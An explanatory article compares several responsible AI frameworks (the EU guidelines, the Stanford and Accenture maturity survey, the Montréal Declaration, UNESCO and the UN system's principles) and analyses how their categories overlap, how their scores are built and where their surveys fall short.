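# Ten-dimension frameworks for responsible AI and how their categories overlap

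## What responsible AI frameworks are and how their categories can overlap

A responsible AI framework is a published list of qualities, duties or processes for judging the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, governments, international bodies and academics have all written them. Reliability, fairness, transparency and accountability appear in most of them, and compliance with the law appears in many. Many frameworks have about ten entries.

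*The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025) traces the label "responsible AI" to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms began using it for research on bringing their products closer to social expectations. Governments followed, and the label blurred with older ones such as "AI ethics" and "trustworthy AI". Tollon and Vallor find that it has no settled meaning today. People use it for a field of research, an ambition of governance, a type of product and a whole community. *Unravelling Responsible AI*, by Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, examined twelve earlier reviews of the subject and found that five never defined the term.

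The entries on the lists have blurred edges too, as one very common document shows.

### Where to file a model card

When developers release an AI model, they often publish a short description of its data, uses and limits, usually as a model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed this format as a record of one or two pages. The template covers the developer's name and contact address, intended and out-of-scope uses, and the training and evaluation data. It also has a section for test results broken down by groups such as sex, age and skin type, and by combinations of these.

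A company could file model cards under transparency, accountability, fairness or reliability in its responsible AI framework. Transparency is the obvious choice, because outsiders can learn from a card how the developers built the model and where it falls short. But the card also names the developer, and Mitchell and colleagues expected that people harmed by a model could use the card to pursue remedies, which is a matter of accountability. Fairness fits equally well, because the card breaks down results by group to expose disproportionate errors. Part of the background to the proposal was research showing that commercial computer vision systems made such errors on darker-skinned women. The card also supports reliability, because its statement of intended use helps keep people from running the model in unsuitable conditions.

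Later work has pulled documentation further towards particular entries. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* proposes *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026)

 as its thesis as well as its title, and offers "Fairness Cards" as a remedy. A developer who claims that a model is fair would use such a card to disclose how the testing went, in enough detail for an independent group to repeat it. The card prescribes no definition of fairness and no result, so a developer could fill one in perfectly and still have an unfair model. Reliability has the same gap between document and system. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research in which the performance that providers claimed differed significantly from what independent users got.

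It helps, then, to keep a few terms apart. A dimension is one entry in a framework, whatever its authors call it. A practice is something an organisation does, such as publishing a model card, running a bias audit or keeping an incident log. A measure is a test or metric that shows how far a system has some quality, for example its error rate for one age group. Overlap is the case in which one practice, measure or requirement fits two or more dimensions of the same framework. Five dimensions recur often enough to need a working definition:

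- Reliability: the system performs as intended, consistently, in the conditions its developers built it for.
- Fairness: the system does not disadvantage people or groups without justification.
- Transparency: people can find out that AI is in use, how its developers built it and what its limits are.
- Accountability: named people or bodies answer for the system's effects, and those it harms have a remedy.
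- Lawfulness: the system and its use comply with the law that applies to them.

### Four kinds of entry

A list that includes both reliability and sustainability mixes things that an assessor would check in quite different ways. Reliability is a quality of a system, so an assessor can check it by testing the system. Governance, which appears on many lists, is a process within an organisation. Testing the model won't reveal who approves a release or who reviews complaints. Lawfulness is a limit set by legislators and courts, so the same system can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. Sustainability is a goal for society that a single system can help or hinder but can't achieve alone.

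*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), by researchers at Stanford and Accenture, partly distinguishes processes from qualities by rating an organisation's maturity separately from the operational maturity of its systems. A framework that combines processes and qualities will have overlapping categories however carefully they are worded, because organisations adopt processes to produce qualities. For example, testing before release is a governance process meant to make a system reliable, so it can fall under both governance and reliability.

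### The EU Guidelines and the place of law

Many other frameworks adapt the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published on 8 April 2019. The guidelines were written by a group of 52 experts from universities, industry and civil society, whom the European Commission had brought together in June 2018. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The experts began with four ethical principles drawn from human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these they derived seven "requirements", which are the framework's dimensions, and then a list of questions for checking each one.

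The table lists the seven requirements and what each covers, following Smuha and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The last column sorts them by kind, using the division above. The experts did not sort them by kind themselves.

| Requirement | What it includes | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight | Outside limit and process |
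| Technical robustness and safety | Security, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility | Quality |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, quality and integrity of data, access to data | Quality, process and outside limit |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication | Quality and process |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias, accessibility, stakeholder participation | Quality and process |
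| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, society and democracy | Goal for society |
| Accountability | Auditability, reporting of negative impact, trade-offs, redress | Process |

The EU group's list is unusually complete. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) identified 43 ethical requirements for model documentation by searching 26 sets of guidelines, along with documentation templates and actual model cards. The EU group's checklist, revised in 2020, covered 34 of these by itself, more than any of the study's five batches of five academic papers.

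The seven requirements come under three components of trustworthy AI, which should be lawful, ethical and robust. The requirements spell out the ethical and robust components, and the group set the lawful one aside. The draft of December 2018 had only two components, one of which combined fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles. More than 500 people commented on the draft, and many complained that it conflated ethics with law. At worst, they thought, it invited "ethics-washing", in which a company offers its ethical principles as a substitute for binding rules. The group asked a small legal task force to remove that risk, and the final text split the combined component into the lawful and ethical ones.

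The expert group also left legal compliance off its list because of its mandate. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidance, and an expert group cannot make binding rules. Compliance with existing law was a precondition, so it would have been odd to list it among things a company might choose to do. The group put its proposals for new law in its second document, the Policy and Investment Recommendations of June 2019. Other frameworks include legal compliance in their lists.

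Law and ethics are less separate than the three components suggest. The seven requirements include fundamental rights and privacy, which are both matters of law in the EU, and Smuha grants that existing regulation already contains many of the ethical principles. *Algorithmic accountability*, by the digital rights organisation Access Now, raises a different objection. It argues that the experts, having admitted that law lags behind technology, assumed that ethics should fill the gap and gave too little weight to human rights, a broad and well-defined set of principles that could fill it. Since the group did start from fundamental rights, this objection is weaker against the content of the list than against its status. A right restated as a voluntary requirement has no legal force in that form.

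### Four kinds of overlap

Puhlfürß and colleagues set out to remove overlaps from their taxonomy, though some remain. Their first pass through the academic guidelines gave ten themes, a second pass with more material gave five, and the last gave four. The final themes are reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence. They remark that the guidelines sometimes used contradictory or overlapping structures. The drop from ten themes to four suggests that the length of such a list depends a good deal on how finely its writers divide the themes.

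Even in the final version, the same practice can count under two dimensions. Developers must explain which responsibilities they disclaim under empowerment, and which uses they permit and restrict under beneficence. They can address both requirements by publishing a licence, so anyone adding up practices has to decide whether to count the licence once or twice.

A second kind of overlap occurs when one dimension contains another. Explainability means that someone can give a reason for a particular output, and both the EU group and Puhlfürß and colleagues place it inside transparency. A framework that lists the two separately has an extra entry but covers nothing more. However, combining them into a single transparency score can hide gaps. In the ten model cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues read, information about a model's capabilities was the most common content, and none of the cards covered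 explainability.

Sometimes one dimension is a means to another. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a paper on using a large language model to write model cards, relays the argument that detailed factual documentation improves transparency "and, in turn, accountability". This is plausible, since it is hard to hold anyone to account for a system when nothing about it is public, but transparency does not guarantee accountability. The ten cards had no procedures for contesting harmful behaviour or handling liability claims, and only one gave direct contact details for a group of developers. Classifying a card under accountability because it is open would wrongly suggest that it offers a usable remedy.

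The last kind of overlap comes from language. Smuha mentions that "bias" has different connotations for computer scientists and ethicists. In statistics it can mean any systematic skew in data or estimates, including one that harms nobody, while in ethics it usually means unjustified disadvantage. An entry called "bias testing" might therefore belong under reliability or fairness, depending on who wrote it. "Responsible" is even more ambiguous. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues found it used for accountability, for a company's commitment to society, for a set of principles and practices, for sensible behaviour by users, and for the motives that lead people to follow the principles. If "responsible" means accountable, then a responsible AI framework that lists accountability as one of its ten entries uses the same idea for the whole framework and for one of its parts.

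### Overlap and conflict

Overlap between categories makes classification harder but doesn't necessarily make any system worse. In a conflict, however, improving one dimension worsens another, so somebody has to choose. For example, model cards can be classified under fairness because they report error rates by group, but this reporting can conflict with privacy because testers need to know which group each person in the test data belongs to. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the two must be balanced, and they advise bringing in policy, privacy and legal experts to determine which groups a developer may responsibly infer.

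The first draft of the EU Guidelines gave too little help with trade-offs between principles, and commenters asked for more. The experts added a section on trade-offs, which come under accountability in the final list. They also said that some rights and principles, including human dignity, cannot be balanced against others, and that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not be developed or used in that form. Developers seldom discuss these issues where users would see them. Puhlfürß and colleagues found that guidelines often discuss tensions such as accuracy against fairness or usefulness against privacy, but none of the model cards they examined did.

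## The Stanford and Accenture model and its survey of 1,000 companies

Researchers at Stanford University and the consulting company Accenture built a responsible AI framework to grade companies. They call it a maturity model, a scale of how far an organisation has got in adopting a set of practices. They used it in a survey of 1,000 large companies in early 2024. They released a first version of their paper, *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, in October 2024 and the final one in June 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The choice of dimensions, and of the practices under each, affects companies' grades.

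### Nine defined dimensions and a tenth

The team adapted the EU's seven requirements into seven dimensions for AI systems. "Technical robustness and safety" became reliability, and "human agency and oversight" became human interaction, with more stress on misuse and on people relying too heavily on AI. The team moved cybersecurity into the dimension for privacy and data governance. They thought the EU list neglected how companies organise themselves, so they added dimensions for organisational governance and for leadership and culture.

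The paper defines these nine dimensions. The count of ten comes from Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, a chapter of the AI Index, Stanford's annual report on AI. Anka Reuel, also the paper's lead author, gave some early results there and listed ten dimensions, including lawfulness and compliance. The paper never repeats that total. It mentions lawfulness and compliance as a topic of the questionnaire but omits it from its tables of dimensions.

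| Dimension | What the researchers mean by it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs reliably for all relevant groups, withstands attacks, and has safety measures and fallback plans | EU list |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, data quality and cybersecurity, including control over access | EU list |
| Human interaction | Protection of fundamental rights, limits on misuse, and steps to prevent overreliance | EU list |
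| Transparency | Technical users can explain the system, end users can interpret it, and the developer releases details of its data and design | EU list |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, positive contributions to society, and democratic values | EU list |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Active avoidance of unfair bias, accessible and inclusive design, and a role for stakeholders in it | EU list |
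| Accountability | Systems that auditors can examine, steps to minimise harm, open discussion of trade-offs, and remedies | EU list |
| Organisational governance | Structures, processes and roles that support responsible AI | Added |
| Leadership and culture | Support from top executives, a culture that puts responsibility first, and training | Added |
| Lawfulness and compliance | No definition | Named in the AI Index chapter |

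The researchers warn that the dimensions "can often overlap and interact". In their examples, one dimension helps to achieve another: fairness needs transparency, and accountability supports reliability while depending partly on governance. But the definitions also overlap more directly. Reliability requires a system to work for all relevant groups, which is close to what most frameworks call fairness. The overlap is greater for cybersecurity, which falls under privacy and data governance and is also a component of organisational governance, while resistance to attacks falls under reliability.

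### How answers become scores

Each company gets two scores from 0 to 100. The organisational score covers the two added dimensions, which the team broke into smaller topics such as risk management, buying AI from suppliers, monitoring, and training. There are eight topics according to the text but nine in the table. For most topics, executives chose the statement that best described their company from five options worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points. For example, a company with no official training programme gets 0, one that trains people separately within individual projects gets 25, and one that gives ongoing training to everyone with responsible AI duties gets 100. The organisational score is the average over all the topics.

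The operational score covers the seven system-level dimensions. The questionnaire lists 44 practices under them, and executives placed each practice on a five-step scale from "not applied" to "fully operationalized". Here only the top step earns anything. A practice fully in operation is worth 100 points and any other answer is worth 0, so the average is simply a percentage:

operational score = 100 × (practices fully in operation ÷ practices asked about)

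This rule is much harsher. A company scores 30, which puts it on the second of the model's five levels, if it has three of ten practices fully in operation and is rolling out the other seven. If "rolling out" earned 75 points, as the fourth answer does on the organisational side, the same company would score 82.5 and reach the fourth level.

The number of practices in the formula also varies, because executives answered only for the risks they had earlier marked as relevant to their company, with no penalty for leaving a risk out. A company that named only transparency and fairness would answer for nine practices, and with eight of them fully in operation it would score 89 and reach the top level, while a company that named every risk and had 38 of the 44 practices fully in operation would score 86 and miss it.

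The researchers considered giving some practices more weight than others but chose a simple average, because the importance of a practice depends on context and they saw no objective basis for weights. That is reasonable for single practices, but it gives more weight to dimensions with more practices. Privacy and data governance has eleven practices if cybersecurity is included, and transparency has four. For a company that named every risk, privacy and data governance would make up a quarter of the score and transparency an eleventh. All five well-being practices concern the environment, so the operational score does not measure the social half of that dimension.

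The model has no separate score for lawfulness. It includes legal checks only as individual practices elsewhere, such as checking that a company obtained its data legally.

### Who answered

An outside firm recruited executives through LinkedIn, partnerships and other channels, and offered them incentives to take part. According to Reuel, the survey received almost 15,900 responses before screening. To qualify, a company needed annual revenue of at least $500 million and had to produce, use or sell AI. The respondent had to hold a senior post and have some knowledge of the company's decisions about responsible AI. The screening also removed companies that named no AI risks and expected no AI regulation within five years. The remaining 1,000 companies were therefore large and more alert to responsible AI than average.

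The paper gives inconsistent figures for the range of industries and countries surveyed. The abstract lists 20 industries and 19 geographical regions, while the methods section lists 19 industries and 20 countries. The questionnaire offers 19 industries and 22 countries, and Accenture's report on the survey, *From compliance to confidence*, gives the same figures, so these are probably right. Accenture also gives the survey dates as January to March 2024, while the paper gives February and March. These discrepancies don't change the results much.

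The survey also defined responsible AI for respondents as designing, developing and deploying AI "with good intention" to empower employees and businesses and to affect customers and society fairly and positively. This definition does not mention law, accountability or any test of whether the intended effects occurred.

### The risks that companies named

The questionnaire listed 13 risks, and executives could select all that applied to their current and future AI systems. They most often selected privacy and data governance (51%), followed by security (47%), reliability (45%) and transparency (44%). Fewer selected human interaction (35%), societal risks (33%), environmental risks (30%), fairness (29%), lawfulness (29%) and accountability (26%).

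These percentages show how many companies thought a risk applied to them. The researchers took the low figures for fairness and accountability to mean that companies saw them as less urgent, but the question was not about urgency. The accountability figure is a particular problem because the example executives saw beside that label was a violation of copyright or other intellectual property, which has little to do with the audits and remedies in the definition. The 26% may reflect concern about copyright more than concern about accountability.

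The operational scores of the 71% of companies that did not select fairness include nothing about their fairness practices. An industry could therefore rank well on operational maturity even if many of its members answered no questions about bias.

Answers varied by region. In the early results, Reuel reported that 20% of North American companies named fairness, compared with 31% in Asia and 34% in Europe. For privacy, the shares were 42%, 55% and 56%, respectively. Different laws may explain part of this variation, but so may local habits in answering questionnaires, and the survey cannot separate the two.

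The average company picked 4.4 of the 13 risks. Accenture takes this as evidence that most companies underestimate their exposure. That may be true, but the survey didn't count the risks each company actually faced, and a company that uses only a few bought-in tools might face only a few.

In the survey, 88% of companies also agreed that the developers of generative AI models, rather than the organisations that use them, would be responsible for dealing with the risks. Many of these companies were themselves users. If every company in a supply chain leaves the risks to the developer, accountability practices are likely to stay weak among the companies that offer AI to customers.

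### The levels that companies reached

Most companies did well on organisation and poorly on operation:

| Level | Score | Companies by organisational score | Companies by operational score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 to 12.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Assessing | 12.5 to 37.5 | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Determined | 37.5 to 62.5 | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Managed | 62.5 to 87.5 | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| Optimized | 87.5 to 100 | 8.9% | 0.8% |

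About 9% of companies reached the top level for organisation and 0.8% for operation, but none reached it for both. The average operational score was around 35, and 7% of companies scored zero. The researchers conclude that companies are better at planning than at carrying out their plans. They worry that a company with impressive policies could look better prepared than it is and give customers and the public a false sense of security.

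The direction of this gap is believable, but its size depends heavily on the scoring. A company halfway through everything would score 50 for organisation and 0 for operation. This rule must account for some of the gap, but the team did not publish operation scores with partial credit, so readers cannot tell from the paper how much.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. They left out smaller companies, and their sample does not represent all large companies. People who volunteer for the survey may care more about the subject than those who don't, and executives have reasons to describe their own company favourably. Culture may affect how people use the scales, and some questions had no "not applicable" option. The team tried to limit these effects with anonymity, pre-testing and reverse-worded questions, but a survey like this offers no way to check executives' answers against company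 documents or systems.

Flattering answers would raise both scores, so even 0.8% could be too high, but the all-or-nothing rule lowers the operational score. The small size of the top operational group is another problem. In a sample of 1,000, 0.8% is eight companies, so the 37% that Accenture places in Asia is about three.

The researchers probably interpreted one of their statistical findings backwards. They report that companies with greater exposure to AI regulation scored lower on both scales, and they suggest that regulation complicates the work. But the questionnaire's answers start with being subject to AI regulation already, move on to expecting it within three or five years, and end with "no" and "unsure". If the team numbered the answers in that order, a negative result means that companies with less exposure scored lower. The paper's other calculations imply average scores of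 about 70 for organisation and 37 for operation, and the results on regulation reproduce those averages with this numbering but not with the reverse. Regulated companies would then be the more mature ones, which would also fit the researchers' guess that regulation helps explain the high scores in healthcare.

The paper's figures on who holds responsibility inside companies also need care, because two charts give the same seven percentages for different sets of roles. Its numbers for ethics boards and dedicated executives are therefore not safe to quote.

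### Accenture's version of the results

Accenture helped fund the study, supplied four of its seven authors and sells advice on responsible AI. Accenture's own report uses four stages with more encouraging names: principles, program, practice and pioneer. It places 53% of companies at the "principles" stage for operational maturity, the same share as the paper's two lowest levels combined. It therefore describes a company with none of the practices fully in operation as "setting responsible AI principles".

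Accenture adds a third score, for generative AI, and averages the three with equal weight. On this combined scale, 8% of companies are at the principles stage, 78% at program, 14% at practice and none at pioneer. Accenture acknowledges that the combined score hides large differences between organisational and operational scores. A strong organisational score can make up for a weak operational one, so the combined stage is a poor guide to whether a company's systems are reliable or fair. The executives also estimated that becoming a pioneer would raise a company's AI-related revenue by 18% on average, but this was a guess because no company had become one.

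The survey's low operational figure may also appear in *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation*, a playbook that the World Economic Forum developed with Accenture. The playbook reports that less than 1% of organisations have comprehensively adopted responsible AI. If that number comes from the same survey, it applies to a sample of large companies and not to organisations in general.

### Maturity in 2025

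More recent figures come from a different survey. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the chapter on the subject in the AI Index for 2026, reports an average maturity of 2.3 for 2025, up from 2.0 in 2024. (HAI is the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI.) The scale has four levels:

1. The organisation has developed basic responsible AI practices.
2. It is integrating them into its work.
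3. It has all the necessary practices in place.
4. It has a comprehensive and proactive set of practices in full operation.

The average company was therefore still integrating its practices. Asia-Pacific had the highest regional average (2.5), followed by Europe (2.3), North America (2.2) and Latin America (2.2). The survey had no responses from China, which the Stanford and Accenture questionnaire had included.

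Converting 2.3 out of 4 into a score out of 100 and comparing it with the 2024 results would be a mistake, because the consulting company McKinsey carried out the later survey with its own model. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) lists the model's five dimensions: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls for AI agents, which are systems that can act by themselves. These dimensions do not include fairness, transparency or reliability, so the 2.3 is closer to the organisational score in the Stanford and Accenture survey than to the operational one.

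Even the rise from 2.0 to 2.3 is uncertain, because McKinsey added the dimension for AI agents only in the second year and the sample changed. The earlier round, which McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes, had more than 750 respondents in 38 countries, while the later one had about 500 organisations. McKinsey collected the later answers in December 2025 and January 2026 and labels the 2.3 as a 2026 score, but the AI Index assigns it to 2025.

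In its later survey, McKinsey found that companies with a clear owner for responsible AI, such as a dedicated governance role or an ethics team, had average maturity scores of up to 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those with no clearly accountable function. Naming an owner might raise maturity, but companies that take responsible AI seriously may be more likely both to name an owner and to score higher.

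Fairness again ranked low among the risks. According to Stanford HAI, 30% of organisations considered equity and fairness a relevant risk in 2025, almost the same share as in the Stanford and Accenture survey. Only 22% were actively working to reduce that risk, down from 29% a year earlier.

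## The ten principles of the Montréal Declaration and of UNESCO

The Stanford and Accenture researchers chose their dimensions to grade companies. Two other lists of ten principles concern society as a whole. One is the Montréal Declaration, from a Canadian university, and the other is from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. They cover friendship, schooling and the climate as well as software, and neither has an entry for reliability or lawfulness.

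### How Montréal got from seven values to ten principles

The Université de Montréal presented a first draft of the Montréal Declaration (2018) at a forum in early November 2017 and then opened it to public discussion. The university held 15 workshops over three months and dozens of other events, and by its own count more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders took part. Robohub's *The Montreal Declaration*, a participant's account, adds that the team consulted people online and in bookstores.

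The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac led the team of lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists that wrote the Montréal Declaration. The computer scientists included Yoshua Bengio and Joëlle Pineau, who also directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal. The university and Quebec's public research fund released the final version on 4 December 2018, according to *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an announcement from Mila, an AI research institute in the city.

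The draft Montréal Declaration had seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. According to the project's own account, which Pressenza reprinted, the consultation expanded them to ten. The final list adds solidarity, inclusion, caution and environmental sustainability, and equity seems to have replaced justice. Knowledge is no longer a separate principle, but parts of it remain, with digital literacy under autonomy and open research under democratic participation. The researchers still decided how to turn what they had heard in the consultation into a list.

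The Montréal Declaration calls its dimensions principles:

1. Well-being: AI must help people improve their health and their living and working conditions, and should not add to stress.
2. Respect for autonomy: AI must not impose a way of life, spread propaganda or create dependence by capturing attention.
3. Protection of privacy and intimacy: people control their personal data and can disconnect.
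4. Solidarity: AI must not threaten fulfilling human relationships or replace people in work that depends on them.
5. Democratic participation: people can understand, check and debate the systems that affect them.
6. Equity: AI must not discriminate, and it must help reduce social inequality.
7. Diversity inclusion: AI must not make opinions and behaviour uniform or lock people into profiles.
8. Prudence: developers must anticipate harmful uses and test systems before putting them on the market. (The official PDF calls this dimension "caution".)
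9. Responsibility: only human beings can be responsible for decisions that follow an AI system's recommendations.
10. Sustainable development: AI hardware and data centres must limit their energy use, waste and damage to ecosystems.

These headings cover about 60 more specific requirements, some of which overlap. The democratic participation principle requires organisations to report errors, security breaches and data leaks to the authorities and the people affected. Under the prudence principle, organisations in high-risk sectors should also share errors publicly. A well-kept incident log would help considerably in meeting both requirements.

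The Montréal Declaration's principles of democratic participation and prudence conflict over access. Democratic participation includes keeping AI research open to all, while prudence favours restricting access to an algorithm when its misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. Under the preamble, the principles are to be interpreted coherently and in context, but they aren't ranked.

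### UNESCO's values, principles and policy areas

UNESCO's member states asked for a global standard on AI ethics in November 2019. An expert group started work online in March 2020, and UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) followed in September. Experts nominated by governments then negotiated the wording in two online sessions in April and June 2021, with around 300 participants according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). On 23 November 2021 all 193 member states adopted the result, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which they apply voluntarily.

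The Recommendation has three layers. At the top are four values:

- human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity
- a flourishing environment
- diversity and inclusiveness
- peaceful, just and interconnected societies

Ten principles, the framework's dimensions, turn these values into something more concrete:

1. Proportionality and do no harm: the use of AI should not exceed what a legitimate aim requires, and organisations should assess the risk of harm.
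2. Safety and security: organisations should prevent both unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack.
3. Fairness and non-discrimination: AI should not reinforce discrimination, and its benefits should be available to everyone.
4. Sustainability: there should be continuous assessment of AI's human, social, cultural, economic and environmental effects.
5. Right to privacy, and data protection: data handling should respect international law, with privacy built into the design.
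6. Human oversight and determination: it should always be possible to trace responsibility to a person or legal entity.
7. Transparency and explainability: people should know when AI informs a decision and have access to reasons if the decision affects their rights.
8. Responsibility and accountability: those who build and use AI should answer for it, with audits and protection for whistleblowers.
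9. Awareness and literacy: the public should learn enough about AI and data to make informed choices.
10. Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration: many groups should take part in governing AI, and the rules should keep up with the technology.

The bottom layer contains the instructions to governments, grouped into eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, international development, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being.

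In theory, the values support the principles, and the policy areas put both into practice. But UNESCO does not match each principle to a value or policy area, and some topics appear in more than one layer. The environment, for example, is a value, part of the sustainability principle and a policy area. Gender has its own policy area but no principle, so a company that adopted only the ten principles would miss most of what the Recommendation contains on women's pay and their place in AI research.

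The Montréal Declaration also had some influence on UNESCO's text. *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Barcelona research centre CIDOB, describes how Mila and the Algora Lab at the Université de Montréal led a citizen deliberation for the UNESCO consultation. Some of the wording is almost identical. Both texts protect the "scope of lifestyle choices", and both call for health services to consider a patient's relationships with family and staff. Agreement between the two lists is therefore not good evidence that separate groups reached the same conclusion.

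### The UN's list for its own use of AI

The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adapts UNESCO's list to the UN's own organisations. UNESCO and the technology office of the UN Secretariat led the drafting, a committee approved the text in July 2022, and the heads of the UN's organisations endorsed it in September.

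This list also has ten entries, because it splits "proportionality and do no harm" in two and drops awareness and literacy. It replaces UNESCO's long entry on governance with "inclusion and participation", adds data governance to privacy, and changes "human oversight and determination" to "human autonomy and oversight". Most of these changes make sense for a group of organisations that use AI themselves. These organisations do not run national school systems, but they do have to decide whether a task needs AI at all, which the separate entry on "defined purpose, necessity and proportionality" covers.

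### Matching the three lists

The table below matches the principles of the Montréal Declaration to those of UNESCO based on their content, so some appear more than once.

| Subject | Montréal Declaration | UNESCO | UN system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Prudence | Proportionality and do no harm; safety and security | Do no harm; defined purpose, necessity and proportionality; safety and security |
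| Fair treatment | Equity; diversity inclusion | Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and non-discrimination |
| Privacy | Protection of privacy and intimacy | Right to privacy, and data protection | Right to privacy, data protection and data governance |
| Human control | Respect for autonomy; responsibility | Human oversight and determination | Human autonomy and oversight |
| Openness | Democratic participation | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
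| Answering for effects | Responsibility | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility and accountability |
| Taking part in decisions | Democratic participation | Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration | Inclusion and participation |
| Environment | Sustainable development | Sustainability | Sustainability |
| Public knowledge of AI | Part of respect for autonomy | Awareness and literacy | No entry |
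| Human relationships | Solidarity | No entry | No entry |
| Well-being | Well-being | No entry | No entry |

The Montréal and UNESCO lists match most closely on privacy. They match less closely on the environment, because Montréal's principle covers only the environment, while UNESCO's also covers social, cultural and economic goals.

Only the Montréal Declaration lists solidarity as a principle, where it mostly concerns ties between people. For example, it discourages cruelty towards robots that look like humans or animals. UNESCO uses the word in its value of peaceful societies and again under fairness, where the most technologically advanced countries have a "responsibility of solidarity" towards the least advanced. That is a duty between states to share the benefits of AI, which is rather different from Montréal's principle.

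Prudence is also a separate principle only in Montréal's list, but UNESCO covers much of the same content in different places. Risk assessment comes under "do no harm", and the precautionary principle appears outside the list of principles, in the policy area on the environment. There, UNESCO wants governments to favour precaution when nobody can show that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that safeguards justify its use.

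UNESCO made awareness and literacy a full principle, the closest match in either final list to the "knowledge" that Montréal had dropped. Unlike most of the other dimensions, it describes the public. A developer can change a system to make it more private or secure, but no such change will teach a population to read its outputs critically. That takes schools, libraries and the media, so the principle suits a document for governments better than a company's scorecard.

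### Where reliability and lawfulness went

None of the three lists has a reliability dimension. The Montréal Declaration covers reliability mainly under prudence, which requires systems to meet strict standards of reliability, security and integrity before they go on the market. Under democratic participation, it also requires that people be able to verify that systems do what their developers programmed them to do.

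UNESCO's nearest principle, safety and security, is about harm and attacks, so it would probably not cover a transcription service that garbles one sentence in ten without endangering anyone. The proportionality principle might cover it, since it requires an AI method to suit its context and rest on rigorous science. UNESCO's policy areas include more direct requirements, under which certification schemes should monitor robustness and AI systems for health should be scientifically proven.

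The Montréal Declaration also ties responsibility to reliability. If an AI system causes harm even though it was reliable and people used it as intended, "it is not reasonable to place blame" on those who developed or used it. UNESCO holds that ethical responsibility and liability should always be attributable to someone involved with the system. The two positions are compatible if a company can owe compensation without being to blame, as happens under some liability laws. But the Montréal text doesn't require anyone to pay compensation, so a patient harmed by a reliable diagnostic tool could be left without a remedy. The crosswalk puts the two entries in the same row without noting this difference.

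Montréal's list omits lawfulness because its writers saw law as the next step. In testimony to Canada's Parliament, published on openparliament.ca, the Declaration's lead author argued that ethical principles must come first, followed by standards, regulations and legislation. The clause closest to lawfulness, under responsibility, holds people responsible for a crime if they authorise an AI system to commit it or negligently allow it to.

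UNESCO's list has no separate entry for lawfulness because most of the list already refers to law. Fairness, privacy, data use and responsibility all refer to international law, and any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis. To judge whether a system is lawful, an assessor would have to check at least four dimensions. This is reasonable in a text for states, which already have legal obligations and make the laws that companies follow. It is less helpful to a company that wants one person to be in charge of compliance.

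### Entries that join two ideas

Several of UNESCO's principles contain two ideas. For example, UNESCO defines transparency as giving people appropriate information about a system, and explainability as making its results intelligible. But the definitions overlap. Transparency can include insight into what influenced a particular decision, and if a decision has lasting or serious effects, its outcome counts as transparent only when it comes with a meaningful explanation.

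An organisation can provide transparency without explainability, or the reverse. A bank could publish the code and training data of its lending model and still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. Another bank could keep its model secret but give every applicant clear reasons. Both might claim progress on "transparency and explainability", although only the second would have helped the applicant.

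UNESCO's joint entry for transparency and explainability also obscures their different trade-offs. UNESCO accepts that both may have to be balanced against privacy, safety and security. Publishing code or data can threaten all three, but telling one person the reasons for one decision usually carries much less risk. An organisation could use the joint wording to refuse an explanation on grounds that apply only to publishing code or data.

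Montréal's shorter label, democratic participation, covers the same subject more precisely. Creators must be able to understand how a system makes decisions that affect people's lives. Those people should get a justification in language they understand, like one they would expect from a human decision-maker. Authorities must have access to the code. The public must also have access to code that government bodies use for decisions, unless its misuse would be seriously dangerous. Each duty is owed to a different audience, so an assessor can check them one at a time.

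UNESCO covers responsibility and accountability in one entry and does not define them separately. The entry's first paragraph is mostly about who bears responsibility and liability, and the second is about ways of holding them to it, such as audits, impact assessments and protection for whistleblowers. A company could do one without the other, for example by naming a responsible executive but never allowing an audit, or by commissioning annual audits that no one has to act on.

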